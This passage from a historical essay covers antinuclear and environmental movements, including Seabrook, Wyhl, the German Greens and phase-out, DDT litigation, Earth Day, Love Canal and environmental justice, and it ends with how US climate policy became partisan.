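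The alliance planned a larger occupation for June 1978. New Hampshire's attorney general, Thomas Rath, offered it the site for a legal rally if it called off the civil disobedience. Members who lived near Seabrook worried about losing their neighbors' support. The coordinating committee accepted the offer as an emergency decision, without first getting the local groups' agreement. Nearly 20,000 people came to the rally, many more than had occupied the site, but many activists never forgave the committee. Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath* records that many members date the alliance's decline from this decision.

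Consensus suits people who are about to risk arrest together because it protects each of them from being forced into an action they reject, but it works poorly when an opponent makes an offer with a deadline. Consulting every group would have let a few block the rally, but by not doing so the committee broke the rule that made people trust the alliance. In October 1979 a breakaway coalition tried to occupy the site by more militant means and failed. The following January the alliance agreed to support any protest that avoided "violence against people", as The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics* reported, but it never regained its size. One of the two Seabrook reactors began commercial operation in 1990, after the utility had canceled the other and gone bankrupt.

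### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and then none for almost three decades. They eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The collapse in orders began before protesters occupied the Seabrook site and four years before Three Mile Island. Slower growth in demand best explains the timing. American electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, but it grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed the plants they had planned.

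Opponents contributed to nuclear power's decline mainly by making reactors slower and more expensive to build. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* cites research finding that stricter safety requirements in the 1970s doubled the materials and labor needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work. Delay also added interest costs. A utility that has spent $1 billion of borrowed money at 10 percent interest owes about $1.77 billion after six years, without having sold any electricity. Kolb concludes that the economic case against nuclear power was partly political in origin. That is fair, but protest didn't cause some of the delay. Utilities also postponed plants they no longer needed, and regulators would have learned from operating problems without any campaign.

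Orders for new reactors had almost stopped by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident did not cause that decline. It did bring new safety requirements for plants under construction, which led to more cancellations, and it made a revival of orders much less likely.

### Winegrowers and scientists at Wyhl

Wyhl is a village of about 3,000 people near the Rhine, in the wine country north of Freiburg. In 1973 the state of Baden-Württemberg and its power company planned to build what would then have been the world's largest nuclear power station there. Winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers could harm their grapes by making the valley foggier and damper. Students from Freiburg raised concerns about radiation. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, activists joined with a local hunting association to hire scientists to study the plant's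 effects. The state's premier warned that without nuclear energy the lights would go out by 1980.

French and German farmers in the coalition had already occupied the site of a planned lead factory across the border at Marckolsheim. In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the Wyhl site. The police removed them, but within days several thousand people reoccupied it and stayed for most of the year. They ran an adult-education program in the woods, where scientists lectured to farmers. The historian Stephen Milder argues in *Between Grassroots Protest and Green Politics* that officials did much to widen the movement, because local people who thought the state had treated them dishonestly came to see a dispute about vineyards as one about democracy.

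In March 1975 a court in Freiburg withdrew an order that had allowed construction of the Wyhl nuclear plant to go ahead during a lawsuit. The state, the builder and the protesters later agreed on a moratorium, and the plant was never built. Other groups tried to copy the Wyhl occupation at Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany, where they fought pitched battles with the police. Milder explains in *The New Watch on the Rhine* that the Wyhl occupation had followed years of alliance building and many smaller actions, and that the police had also learned from it.

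Even so, the violence at Brokdorf in 1976 put nuclear power on the national agenda and divided the governing Social Democrats and Free Democrats. Parliament had recently amended the law so that a plant could get a license only if its builder took every precaution that current science and technology showed to be necessary. Judges now had to consider disagreements among scientists, and opponents needed scientists who could testify. The government also tied licenses to progress on waste disposal, and it issued no construction licenses between July 1977 and July 1982.

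### The Öko-Institut and the Greens

Scientists and activists from the Wyhl campaign founded the Öko-Institut (Institute for Applied Ecology) in Freiburg in 1977 because the groups fighting reactors in court could find few specialists independent of the industry. The founders wanted a permanent staff instead of volunteers recruited for each case. In 1980 the institute published *Energiewende* ("energy transition"), a study arguing that West Germany could prosper without oil or uranium. The title later became the name of national policy.

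The Öko-Institut and the Union of Concerned Scientists both easily pass the ten-year test, but they ended up with different relationships to government. In a 1987 book, excerpted in The Scientist as *The NRC Puts Safety Second* (1987), the union was still complaining that the American nuclear regulator's first loyalty was to the industry. The Öko-Institut became a regular adviser to government, and its staff wrote *Climate and environmental impact of nuclear power* (2026) for the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's federal environment agency.

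One reason for the difference is that the German movement also founded a political party. The Greens organized nationally in 1980 and won 1.5 percent of the vote that year. In March 1983 they won 5.6 percent and entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, with 27 seats. Their opposition to new American missiles probably helped them as much as their opposition to reactors. The party had already taken votes from larger parties in state elections, which Kolb considers one reason the Social Democrats and Free Democrats could not ignore the protests.

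After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the Social Democrats called for closing Germany's reactors, and in 1998 they formed a national government with the Greens. Their 2002 law banned new reactors and limited the life of existing ones. Angela Merkel's government extended those lifetimes in 2010, but in March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it reversed itself and shut the oldest reactors. That month voters in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, gave the Greens enough seats to lead a state government for the first time. The Bundestag then voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Merkel was a conservative with a doctorate in physics. The Greens had made nuclear power an issue on which her party could lose elections, though their seats in parliament were not the reason she changed her mind.

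### How much political systems explain

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Kitschelt compared movements in four countries that had similar complaints and opponents. He asked how easily new demands could enter each political system and how well each government could carry out its decisions. He expected outsiders to work through official channels where these were open and to confront the state where they were closed. If the state was also weak at carrying out its plans, they could at least obstruct it. Each country had a different combination of openness and ability to carry out decisions, and the delays he calculated fit the part of his theory about that ability well.

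| Country | Access for new demands | Capacity to carry out policy | Average reactor delay, early 1980s | Average delay, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open | Weak | 73.7 months | 86 months |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 42.2 months | 56 months |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 17.2 months | 26 months |
| France | Closed | Strong | 15.9 months | 16 months |

With only one country in each cell, any other difference between them could explain the results. Kolb, who worked at a German foundation that supports social movements, tested a similar idea on eighteen countries. He measured the share of each country's intended reactors that were either never built or shut down after protest. Openness made no significant difference across all eighteen countries, but it did when he removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents had stopped nuclear power before it began.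 Disagreement among political leaders was the strongest predictor in both analyses.

Kolb ranked West Germany among the most open countries because of its federal system and strong courts, whereas Kitschelt had classified its access as closed. This disagreement over the country meant to illustrate the theory supports Dieter Rucht's objection in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990) that the concept of openness was too simple to account for the variety of movements and tactics.

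The two countries had different electoral rules. West Germany gave seats in proportion to votes to any party that won at least 5 percent, so 5.6 percent was enough for a parliamentary group with staff and speaking time. An American party that won 5.6 percent in each of the 435 House districts would have no seats. Its supporters would have to persuade one of the two large parties, as the freeze campaign did in 1984. But proportional representation was not enough for an antinuclear movement to succeed. Belgium used it, and its movement failed before 1986. Proportional representation also does not explain why reactor licensing in West Germany stopped in 1977, six years before the Greens entered the Bundestag.

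American and German courts differed less than the overall contrast between the two countries suggests. American judges also sided with environmentalists, most notably in 1971, when they ordered the AEC to comply with environmental law in its licensing. Kitschelt found that by 1986 no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked a license. Lawsuits usually only delayed plants. The electoral system mattered most later, when the dispute was over existing plants. Utilities in both countries had lost interest in building new ones, but only Germany had a party in government that had promised to close those already running.

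### The cost in emissions

The strongest objection to the German result is that the country closed reactors, which emit almost no carbon dioxide, while it was still burning coal. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimate that without the phase-out Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths from air pollution and 230 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions, about a third of what the country now emits in a year. They also estimate that fossil fuels would have supplied about 27 percent of its electricity in 2023 instead of 47 percent. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, puts the extra emissions at 950 million tons.

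Estimates from two critics of the same policy differ fourfold, which shows how much depends on what Germany would otherwise have built. Agora Energiewende, a Berlin research group that supports the energy transition, replies that critics should not overstate the effect on overall emissions. It adds that the German grid now needs flexible supply and demand, which most German analysts do not expect nuclear plants to provide. It also says that the utilities do not want to reopen their reactors, mainly because of the cost. Those are good reasons not to restart the reactors, but they do not show that Germany was right to close them.

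A better defense of closing the reactors is that the coalition that passed the first phase-out law had also passed generous subsidies for wind and solar power in 2000. If the promise to close reactors helped build support for those subsidies, the phase-out deserves some credit for Germany's renewable power, though nobody can measure how much. The European Union also caps total emissions from power stations, so lower emissions elsewhere may have offset some of Germany's extra carbon dioxide, but that would not have helped people breathing the smoke from German coal.

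Germany's decision to close its reactors before its coal plants is much harder to defend. It set a deadline of 2022 for the reactors and, in a 2020 law, 2038 for coal. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the Green economy minister, Robert Habeck, was willing to keep only two of the last three reactors available, and only for a few months. Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered all three to run until April 15, 2023, when they closed.

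## Environmental scientists, Earth Day and the toxic-waste activists

The Union of Concerned Scientists made its name by questioning witnesses at hearings on reactor safety. A few years earlier, scientists on Long Island had used much the same method against the insecticide DDT. This method helped create American environmental law and let national environmental groups win without much support from workers or poor neighborhoods. By 1990 many workers and people in poor neighborhoods had come to distrust those groups.

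### DDT on trial

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* alarmed the public about pesticides in 1962, but few policies changed. In 1966 Carol Yannacone sued the mosquito control commission of Suffolk County, on Long Island, over a fish kill that she blamed on DDT. Her husband, Victor, represented her, and local scientists supplied the evidence. One of them, the chemist Charles Wurster, helped measure DDT in a nearby salt marsh. Plankton there contained 0.04 parts per million, and a ring-billed gull contained 75, nearly 2,000 times as much. DDT breaks down slowly and collects in fat, so animals keep most of the DDT they eat and pass it on to their predators, which meant that spraying too light to harm plankton could still kill birds.

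Yannacone explained in *Using Courts of Equity to Protect Our Environment* (1967) that the suit was really against DDT, whose real defenders included the state's agriculture and health departments. A mosquito commissioner ate some of the pesticide in public to show that it was safe, according to The Washington Post (2023). The judge halted the spraying while he considered the suit. He eventually dismissed it, but the county did not go back to DDT. "We won while losing," a founder of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) says in the group's *Remembering pioneer Charles Wurster*. Ten people signed the papers that created EDF in 1967, when it had no office, staff or members.

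EDF looked for proceedings in which somebody had to answer its evidence. Officials can ignore a journal article, but at a hearing their witnesses must testify, a lawyer can question them for hours, and the examiner has to write a decision that a court can review. EDF claimed in its prospectus of about 1970, now at Stony Brook University, that testimony "from the witness stand" influenced policy far more than journals or advisory panels did. The method needed few members because an examiner weighs the evidence regardless of how many supporters a group has. One plaintiff with a right to sue was enough, if scientists would testify without pay.

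Wisconsin law let citizens ask a state agency to rule whether a substance polluted the water. In hearings that ran from December 1968 to May 1969, EDF's scientists testified in Madison and Yannacone cross-examined the manufacturers' experts. By the time the examiner ruled that DDT was a pollutant, the state had already banned most uses of it. EDF had also asked the federal government to cancel DDT's registration, without which nobody could sell it. In January 1971 an appeals court ordered the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to start the cancellation process. After seven months of hearings and about 125 witnesses, the EPA's examiner recommended keeping DDT's main uses. In June 1972 the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him and banned nearly all of them, with exceptions for public health emergencies.

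That outcome does not quite fit the prospectus, because the examiner who heard the testimony was not persuaded and Ruckelshaus, a political appointee, reached the opposite conclusion. The hearings gave Ruckelshaus a record he could defend in court, and public opinion made the ban attractive. The Washington Post reasonably credits a combination of lawsuits and public pressure. Farmers had also been using less DDT as insects became resistant, and American use fell from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971.

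### Earth Day and the Dirty Dozen

Public pressure was most visible on April 22, 1970, when about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day. Senator Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat, had proposed a national environmental teach-in, and a young activist named Denis Hayes ran the central office. Local organizers planned their own events, and scientists such as Barry Commoner spoke at many of them. In *Give Earth a Chance*, Rome credits the movement's growth to liberals, discontented middle-class women and student protesters. Students at the University of Michigan were selling "Give Earth a Chance" buttons in 1969, having adapted the slogan from an antiwar chant.

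Unions helped too. Hayes later called the United Auto Workers the largest contributor to Earth Day because it paid for much of the printing, postage and telephone calls. Its members built the cars that caused much of the smog, but they also breathed fumes inside the factories and lived nearby.

The organizers had mobilized millions of people but had no lasting membership to send into an election, so they chose a campaign that a few hundred volunteers could affect. They named twelve members of the House, ten Republicans and two Democrats, the "Dirty Dozen" and promised to defeat them. According to Hayes, quoted in Legal Planet's *The Dirty Dozen Rides Again* (2019), the organizers chose people with terrible environmental records who were in tight races, in districts with a local environmental problem that voters cared about. Students went door to door, although many were too young to vote.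 HuffPost's *Earth Day 2017* (2017) counts seven of the twelve as defeated, including both Democrats.

Seven of the twelve targeted House members lost in 1970, when about 95 percent of members who sought another term won. But the organizers had chosen vulnerable targets, and Hayes says in Greentech Media's *Earth Day's Unsung Hero* that they passed over some more hostile members whose seats looked safe. Most of the twelve were also Republicans, and the president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm election, as it did that year. The students probably decided some close races, but nobody can say how many.

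Pete McCloskey, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored Earth Day, told KQED in *Co-Sponsor of First Earth Day Hopes to Repeat Its Political Impact* that the defeats opened the way for the great environmental laws of 1971 to 1974, among which he included the Clean Air Act. But that act became law while the defeated members were still in office, when the environment did not yet divide the parties. The House passed its version in June 1970 with a single vote against, the Senate passed its own unanimously in September, and Nixon signed the final bill on December 31. He had signed the National Environmental Policy Act on January 1 of that year, before Earth Day.

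Nixon had his own reasons to act on the environment. Distillations, a history of science magazine, notes that he had almost no environmental record but recognized the movement's power around the time of his election, and that his adviser John Ehrlichman cared about conservation. Nixon also expected to run in 1972 against Senator Edmund Muskie, a leader on pollution. This history suggests that Earth Day was more a sign of public opinion that politicians were already following, and a reason for them to move faster.

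The Dirty Dozen campaign's clearest effect was on water policy. Its first target to lose was George Fallon of Maryland, chairman of the House Public Works Committee, whom Paul Sarbanes beat in the Democratic primary. John Blatnik of Minnesota, who had worked on federal water pollution laws since the 1950s, became chairman. In 1972 Congress passed the Clean Water Act over Nixon's veto. Fallon could have obstructed the bill, though the margins were so large that some version would probably have passed anyway.

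### Oil workers and loggers

Scientists who studied workplace disease found a partner in the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union. From the late 1960s Tony Mazzocchi, the union's legislative director, brought scientists and doctors to meet members, who described the chemicals they handled and their symptoms. The workers did not know how the chemicals affected their health, and the companies kept the medical records that could have shown them.

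In January 1973 several thousand members struck against Shell, which refused to bargain over health and safety. According to the IWW, a radical labor organization, the union demanded a joint safety committee, paid time for the committee's worker members, independent inspectors, company data on deaths and disease, and medical examinations at Shell's expense. The inspections, data and examinations would have given scientists evidence they could not otherwise obtain. Environmental groups backed a national boycott of Shell, but cooperation was looser at street level. The Harvard Crimson's *Union Calls Shell Boycott* describes union speakers on Boston Common competing with an Earth Day rally on the other side of the park.

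The strikers accepted weak, nonbinding terms after about four months, when the union was almost out of money and Shell had reached a separate settlement at a Texas plant. But the other oil companies had already agreed to strong health and safety clauses. The mutual interest outlasted the strike, and in 1981 unions and the Sierra Club formed a network to defend workplace safety and clean air rules against the Reagan administration. In These Times' *In 3,800-Worker Strike, the Ghost of Tony Mazzocchi Still Haunts Big Oil* credits Mazzocchi with uniting workers worried about their own health with communities worried about pollution from the same plants.

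Loggers in the Pacific Northwest had no such common interest with environmentalists in the dispute over the northern spotted owl. The owl nests mainly in old forest, and a pair may hunt over thousands of acres, so protecting it meant leaving valuable timber standing. Environmental groups used EDF's method, with biologists supplying the evidence and lawyers from the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund taking it to court. In 1988 a federal judge found that the government had ignored its own experts when it refused to protect the owl. The government listed the owl as threatened in 1990, and in 1991 another judge stopped most new timber sales in its national forest habitat.

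Loggers drove convoys of trucks to protest rallies, often with their employers' encouragement, and displayed bumper stickers reading "Save a Logger, Eat an Owl". Industry groups forecast as many as 100,000 lost jobs, several times what government economists expected. Automation and a deep recession had already eliminated many timber jobs before the owl was listed as threatened, but the court orders hurt the towns that depended on federal timber. In 1994 the Clinton administration's plan cut planned logging on the region's federal land to about a quarter of its 1980s level and offered about $1.2 billion in economic aid, which came too late for many mill workers.

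The historian Erik Loomis argues in *This Day in Labor History* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2016) that workers who feel their jobs are under attack will attack environmentalists, especially where good jobs are scarce. The owl campaign fits his description. Shell's workers wanted their existing jobs made safer, while the owl's defenders wanted less logging. There was still some room for a bargain, since many loggers and environmentalists opposed exporting whole logs that local mills could have sawn. But the environmental groups could sue without winning over the loggers, and their success in court gave them little reason to try.

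### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker chemical company buried about 21,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It sold the land to the school board for a dollar, with a warning about the chemicals. The board built a school there, and later construction broke the clay that sealed the waste. By the 1970s chemicals were seeping into basements. Consultants urged the city to cover the canal and install drains, but CHEJ's *Love Canal Chronology* records that the city only put window fans in a few homes. An EPA official described children returning from play with burns on their hands and faces. One father told him it was terrifying to have five birth defect cases in so small a community.

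In August 1978 the state declared a health emergency and agreed to move the 239 families closest to the canal. Hundreds of others had to stay. Lois Gibbs, a 27-year-old mother whose son had developed epilepsy after starting at the school, had spent the summer collecting signatures to close it. She became president of the new Love Canal Homeowners Association. When Gibbs marked sick households on a map, many lay in lines, and illness did not simply decline with distance from the canal. Older residents recognized the lines as streambeds that builders had filled in. These "swales" could carry chemicals underground to homes far from the canal.

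Gibbs took the idea to Beverly Paigen, a biologist. Residents telephoned their neighbors to ask about their health, and Paigen compared households on historically wet ground with those on dry ground. In March 1979 she presented the results to a House subcommittee in *Health Hazards at Love Canal*, reporting more miscarriages, birth defects and other illness in the wet areas. The association's most quoted figure, that 56 percent of children born between 1974 and 1978 had a birth defect, came from a very small number of births.

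State health officials objected that the interviewers were residents who wanted the government to move them, and that nobody had checked the answers against medical records. These objections were serious because worried parents remember and report more illness, and the volunteers knew which houses their theory predicted would be worst. Comparing wet homes with dry ones gave some protection against exaggeration, since families on dry ground also wanted to leave.

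The state's approach also had a weakness, since it grouped homes mainly by distance from the canal. Suppose 20 of the 100 homes on a street lie over a swale and have twice the normal rate of miscarriages. The street's overall rate will be only 20 percent above normal, which officials could easily put down to chance. When the state examined the wet areas separately, it found enough cause for concern that in February 1979 it advised pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. In 1984 two of its researchers reported in *Science* that babies from the swale area had been unusually likely to have low birth weights, but only from 1940 to 1953, roughly the years of dumping. This finding supports Gibbs's map more than Paigen's figures for the 1970s.

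The residents had contributed knowledge that the state's scientists lacked. They remembered where the streams had been, and women would tell a neighbor about a miscarriage that they might not mention to an official. Paigen turned this knowledge into a comparison that other scientists could criticize. Her institute was part of the state health department, so she was contradicting her employer, and she later complained that it had obstructed her research. The residents had less technical training than the AIDS patients who argued with medical researchers a decade later, and they depended heavily on her.

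The relocation owed more to politics than to Paigen's survey, which the government had resisted for more than a year. It gave way when the families could embarrass a president who needed votes. In May 1980 the EPA released a weaker study, which reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents but had no comparison group, and other scientists soon attacked it. Two days after the release, residents held two EPA officials in the association's office for several hours, and Gibbs gave the White House a deadline. President Carter declared a second emergency on May 21, which allowed the government to pay for about 700 families to move temporarily. On October 1, a month before the presidential election, he went to Niagara Falls to sign an agreement to buy their homes.

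Love Canal was the first hazardous-waste case to get major national attention, according to the Online Ethics Center, and in December 1980 Congress created the Superfund program to clean up such sites. Gibbs started a clearinghouse, now called CHEJ, to advise other communities. The homeowners' association had not done well at including the mostly Black tenants of Griffon Manor, a public housing project beside the canal. The tenants did not own homes that the government could buy, and they formed a separate group.

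### The 1990 letters

By 1990 the United States had an estimated 5,000 small environmental groups, most of them fighting local pollution. The Los Angeles Times article *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* describes one in Ponca City, Oklahoma, whose members found orange sludge in their basements. They camped on the lawn of the state capitol for three months and sued Conoco, which agreed to a $23 million settlement. The large national groups, which had hundreds of thousands of members, mainly lobbied Congress and filed lawsuits. George Frampton, president of the Wilderness Society, conceded that some of these groups had "not been much help" with toxic pollution.

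That year activists of color sent two letters to the national groups. One, from civil rights groups, went to eight organizations and raised concerns about their staffing. According to National Geographic's *The Activists Fighting Against the Exclusionary History of the Environmental Movement*, the National Audubon Society had three Black employees out of 315. The Albuquerque-based SouthWest Organizing Project (1990) sent the other in March to the "Group of Ten", which included EDF and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund. About a hundred activists, clergy and academics signed it.

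The Albuquerque letter's signers objected that the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had backed a national monument that took in 13,000 acres of Acoma Pueblo's ancestral land. They also complained that several groups opposed sheep grazing by a successful Chicano cooperative, and that polluters such as Exxon and Dow Chemical gave the groups money. They demanded that the ten groups stop operating in communities of color within 60 days and not resume until leaders hired from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of their staff.

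Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's director, told High Country News, a magazine about the American West, that he first felt "irritation and resentment" at the letter. But he had been trying to persuade a reluctant board to help communities fight toxic waste, and realized the letter could help. In 1991 he and John Adams of the Natural Resources Defense Council attended the first national summit of environmental leaders of color, where they listened to three hours of criticism and had three minutes to reply. The Sierra Club hired its first environmental justice organizer in 1992.

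Twenty years after the letter, High Country News asked the groups what they had done. Fred Krupp of EDF called the letter "galvanizing" but said it ignored good relationships his group already had. The National Parks Conservation Association had run a diversity program from 1996 to 2003. The Sierra Club had gone furthest, with twelve organizers and a budget of about $1 million, a little over 1 percent of its 2008 revenue. Its relations with Native governments remained difficult, and in 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council symbolically banned the club and three other groups from its land for helping to close a power station that bought Hopi coal, although some of the leading opponents of coal were Hopi or Navajo.

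Hiring only partly answered the complaint. According to a reply in High Country News' *Letter of intent*, the activists wanted the big groups to join a wider struggle for economic and social justice, and had not been asking to join those groups' agenda. But the activists' letter did set a staffing target, and later researchers measured staffing.

In 1990 a recruiter for the large groups estimated that minorities held 2 percent of their professional jobs. By 2014 people of color made up about 12 percent of staff at environmental nonprofits. In 2022 they were 36.5 percent of full-time staff at 64 organizations, according to a survey by Green 2.0, which campaigns for diversity in the field, reported in Philanthropy News Digest. The real rise is smaller than it looks because the later surveys included groups such as GreenLatinos, which the letter was not about, and because the country had become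 much more diverse. The top ranks changed less. In 2023, 71 percent of senior staff were white, according to E&E News' *Green groups' diversity push stalls in key areas*. Green 2.0's *2024 Transparency Report* recorded the first fall in people of color at every level since its surveys began, including a 9 percent drop among full-time staff.

Grant money shifted more slowly than jobs did. Foundations gave half of their environmental grants to organizations with budgets of at least $5 million and only 15 percent to the people most affected by local environmental problems, Public News Service (2012) reported. Dorceta Taylor and Molly Blondell of Yale later examined $4.9 billion in grants from 220 foundations and found that white-led organizations received more than 80 percent of the money, according to Access Philanthropy's *Examination of environmental grantmaking practices reveals disparities*.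 Some foundations have since changed their giving under a public pledge. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund raised the share of its climate grants that went to groups led by people of color from 21 to 35 percent in two years, according to Axios' *Philanthropies boost support for BIPOC-led groups* (2023). But the foundations that volunteer their figures are probably the ones that have made progress. The Climate Justice Alliance, a network of grassroots groups, found that in 2020 only 3 percent of climate funding from 50 large American foundations reached groups like its members.

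## How climate policy became a partisan issue in the United States

Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 almost unanimously. In 2022 it passed the largest climate law in American history with no Republican votes, and three years later a Republican Congress repealed much of it. Researchers disagree about why the parties divided, and especially about whether environmentalists could have prevented the split.

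### Heninger's argument

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of artificial intelligence, published a report in 2024 arguing that the partisan split could have been avoided. His polling evidence begins in the mid-1970s, when Democrats were about ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. Concern grew in both parties during the 1980s, faster among Republicans, and by 1990 more than 70 percent of each party said the government spent too little. Over the next twenty years Republican support fell steeply while Democratic support barely moved. On Gallup's environmental questions, the gap between the parties was 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 in 2021.

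Heninger's *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, published by AI Impacts, compares the American partisan gap on the environment with gaps on other issues and in other countries. When Pew asked Americans in 2023 which of 21 policies should be a top priority, the gaps between the parties were largest on protecting the environment (47 points) and climate change (46), about ten points wider than on any other policy. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, seven had no significant partisan gap on climate, and the American gap was almost twice the next largest. South Korea and France have bitter party politics but hardly any division over the environment.

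In AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Heninger infers that conservative ideology did not make the partisan split over climate policy inevitable. Ronald Reagan called the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, "a monumental achievement", and the Senate approved it unanimously. Heninger traces the split to a series of alliances. Al Gore, who had taken classes with the climate scientist Roger Revelle, led House hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. In 1988 James Hansen of NASA said he was "99 percent certain" that the greenhouse effect had arrived, and a few colleagues publicly rebuked him for going beyond the evidence. Environmental groups took up climate change because it united their separate causes. Saving forests, conserving energy and reducing air pollution could all cut carbon dioxide. When Bill Clinton chose Gore as his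 running mate in 1992, the Sierra Club and other groups that had mostly stayed out of party contests endorsed the Democratic ticket.

In 1993 the new administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs), that was easy for opponents to attack. It exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which also emit almost no carbon. To win votes, the administration exempted particular industries, which encouraged others to ask for exemptions too. Congress settled for a small increase in the gasoline tax. Supporting the BTU tax hurt members of Congress in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years.

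The other target was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The Senate had voted unanimously against any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not those of developing countries. Gore flew to Japan to rescue the talks, which produced that kind of treaty. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. Surveys before and after the debate found no change in overall opinion, but strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

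Fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. Conservative think tanks took industry money and hired skeptics, but the Marshall Institute was the only one that regularly published doubts about climate science until the others joined it around 1996. Heninger thinks environmentalists could still have won over some of these think tanks before then.

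He also argues that the split damaged environmental policy. He counted major federal environmental laws since 1945 and found them concentrated in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The United States signed four environmental treaties between 1989 and 2001 that the Senate never ratified. Presidents have since reversed one another's decisions, most visibly over the Paris climate agreement, which Barack Obama joined, Donald Trump left, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again.

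In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger urges movements to recruit allies in both parties, keep trying after one party turns hostile, avoid proposing flawed bills that will lose, and stay silent on unrelated issues. He favors local campaigns because local politics is less partisan, and he wants experts to separate what they know from what they want governments to do. He wrote partly for people worried about AI, whose own dispute over party politics began in earnest in 2022.

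### What the critics say

One reviewer of Heninger's report would have rejected it for an academic conference. Heninger eliminates other explanations and then blames the movement's choices, but gives little direct evidence about those choices. Gore and Clinton made most of the mistakes he describes, and they were politicians with their own reasons. He also doesn't show which Republican could have taken Gore's role. The reviewer suggests that a clash with fossil-fuel companies was coming anyway, and that it came in the 1990s because policies first threatened their profits then.

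The claim that environmentalists neglected Republicans is the weakest part of the report. In 1990 George H. W. Bush signed Clean Air Act amendments that let power companies trade permits for the pollution that causes acid rain, an idea the Environmental Defense Fund had promoted to his White House. One environmental lobbyist remembers working closely with the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, both on the right, until about 2001. By then such cooperation had become risky for fundraising and access on both sides.

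The foreign comparisons are also less useful than they seem. A French reader of *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* objected that France's mainstream right is close to Joe Biden, so French parties have less to disagree about. Heninger replied that the far right there also accepts climate agreements. His British example is weaker now, because in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which most of her party had voted for in 2008.

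*The rise of environmental polarization in Congress* (Lueck, Ramos Pastrana and Torrens, 2024) gives more weight to the parties themselves, which it treats as coalitions of interest groups. Mining, farming and energy companies already leaned Republican, and as the costs of environmental laws became clear, those companies and their opponents each aligned with the party where they already had allies. To measure the effect of party alone, the paper compares places where a Republican barely won with places where a Democrat barely won. Voters in the two are nearly identical, so differences in how their members vote should come from party. The League of Conservation Voters scores legislators from 0 to 100 on environmental votes, and electing the Republican lowered the score by 39 points in the House and 50 in the Senate. This shows how strongly party had come to affect votes, but not why the parties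 took opposite sides.

Other scholars emphasize the role of industry-funded doubt. In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) cites a study of 141 books skeptical of environmental problems, 130 of which had ties to conservative think tanks. She also cites Frederick Mayer's study of television, which describes how Fox News reported a major United Nations climate assessment straightforwardly in February 2007, then switched the same evening to stories about exaggeration and a political agenda. Republican skepticism rose sharply around that time.

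*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) puts more of the responsibility on Democrats. Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 polls with a count of who appeared in climate news, and found that Republican skepticism tended to follow prominent Democrats' statements. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more skeptical. In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, they add that Gore appeared in more than half of Fox's climate stories in 2007, when about three-quarters of Republicans disliked him. But Fox often ridiculed Gore, so the same broadcast could count as a Democratic message or as conservative propaganda, and counting names in news stories can't separate the two.

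Skocpol calculated that the gap between the parties' average conservation scores in Congress grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000. Among voters, the partisan gap on environmental spending was still only ten to fifteen points between the mid-1990s and 2006. Republican legislators therefore moved away from Democrats on the environment long before most Republican voters did. Voters' hostility to Gore cannot explain the split in Congress in the 1990s, though it may explain why voters followed.

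Individual members' records could help show whether fossil-fuel money changed Republicans' votes. If it did, sitting members' scores should have fallen after contributions rose, whereas if the party was becoming more uniform for other reasons, most of the fall should have come from newcomers replacing moderates. Lueck and colleagues found that members who depended more on such money had lower scores, but could not show that the money came first. Australia, which also has a large fossil-fuel industry, had a similar fight without Gore or the BTU tax, and its conservatives repealed a carbon price in 2014. This suggests that a conflict over economic interests would have arisen in the United States anyway, and that bad bills and a partisan spokesman made it worse.

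### The cap-and-trade bill of 2009

By 2007 the large environmental groups were trying to win Republican votes, as Heninger recommends. Their chosen policy, cap and trade, limits total emissions and issues a permit for each ton allowed. Suppose one power station can cut a ton of carbon dioxide for $10 and another for $40. If permits sell for $25, the first makes an extra cut and sells its spare permit to the second, so the reduction costs $10 instead of $40. Both presidential candidates in 2008, Obama and the Republican John McCain, had endorsed versions of cap and trade.

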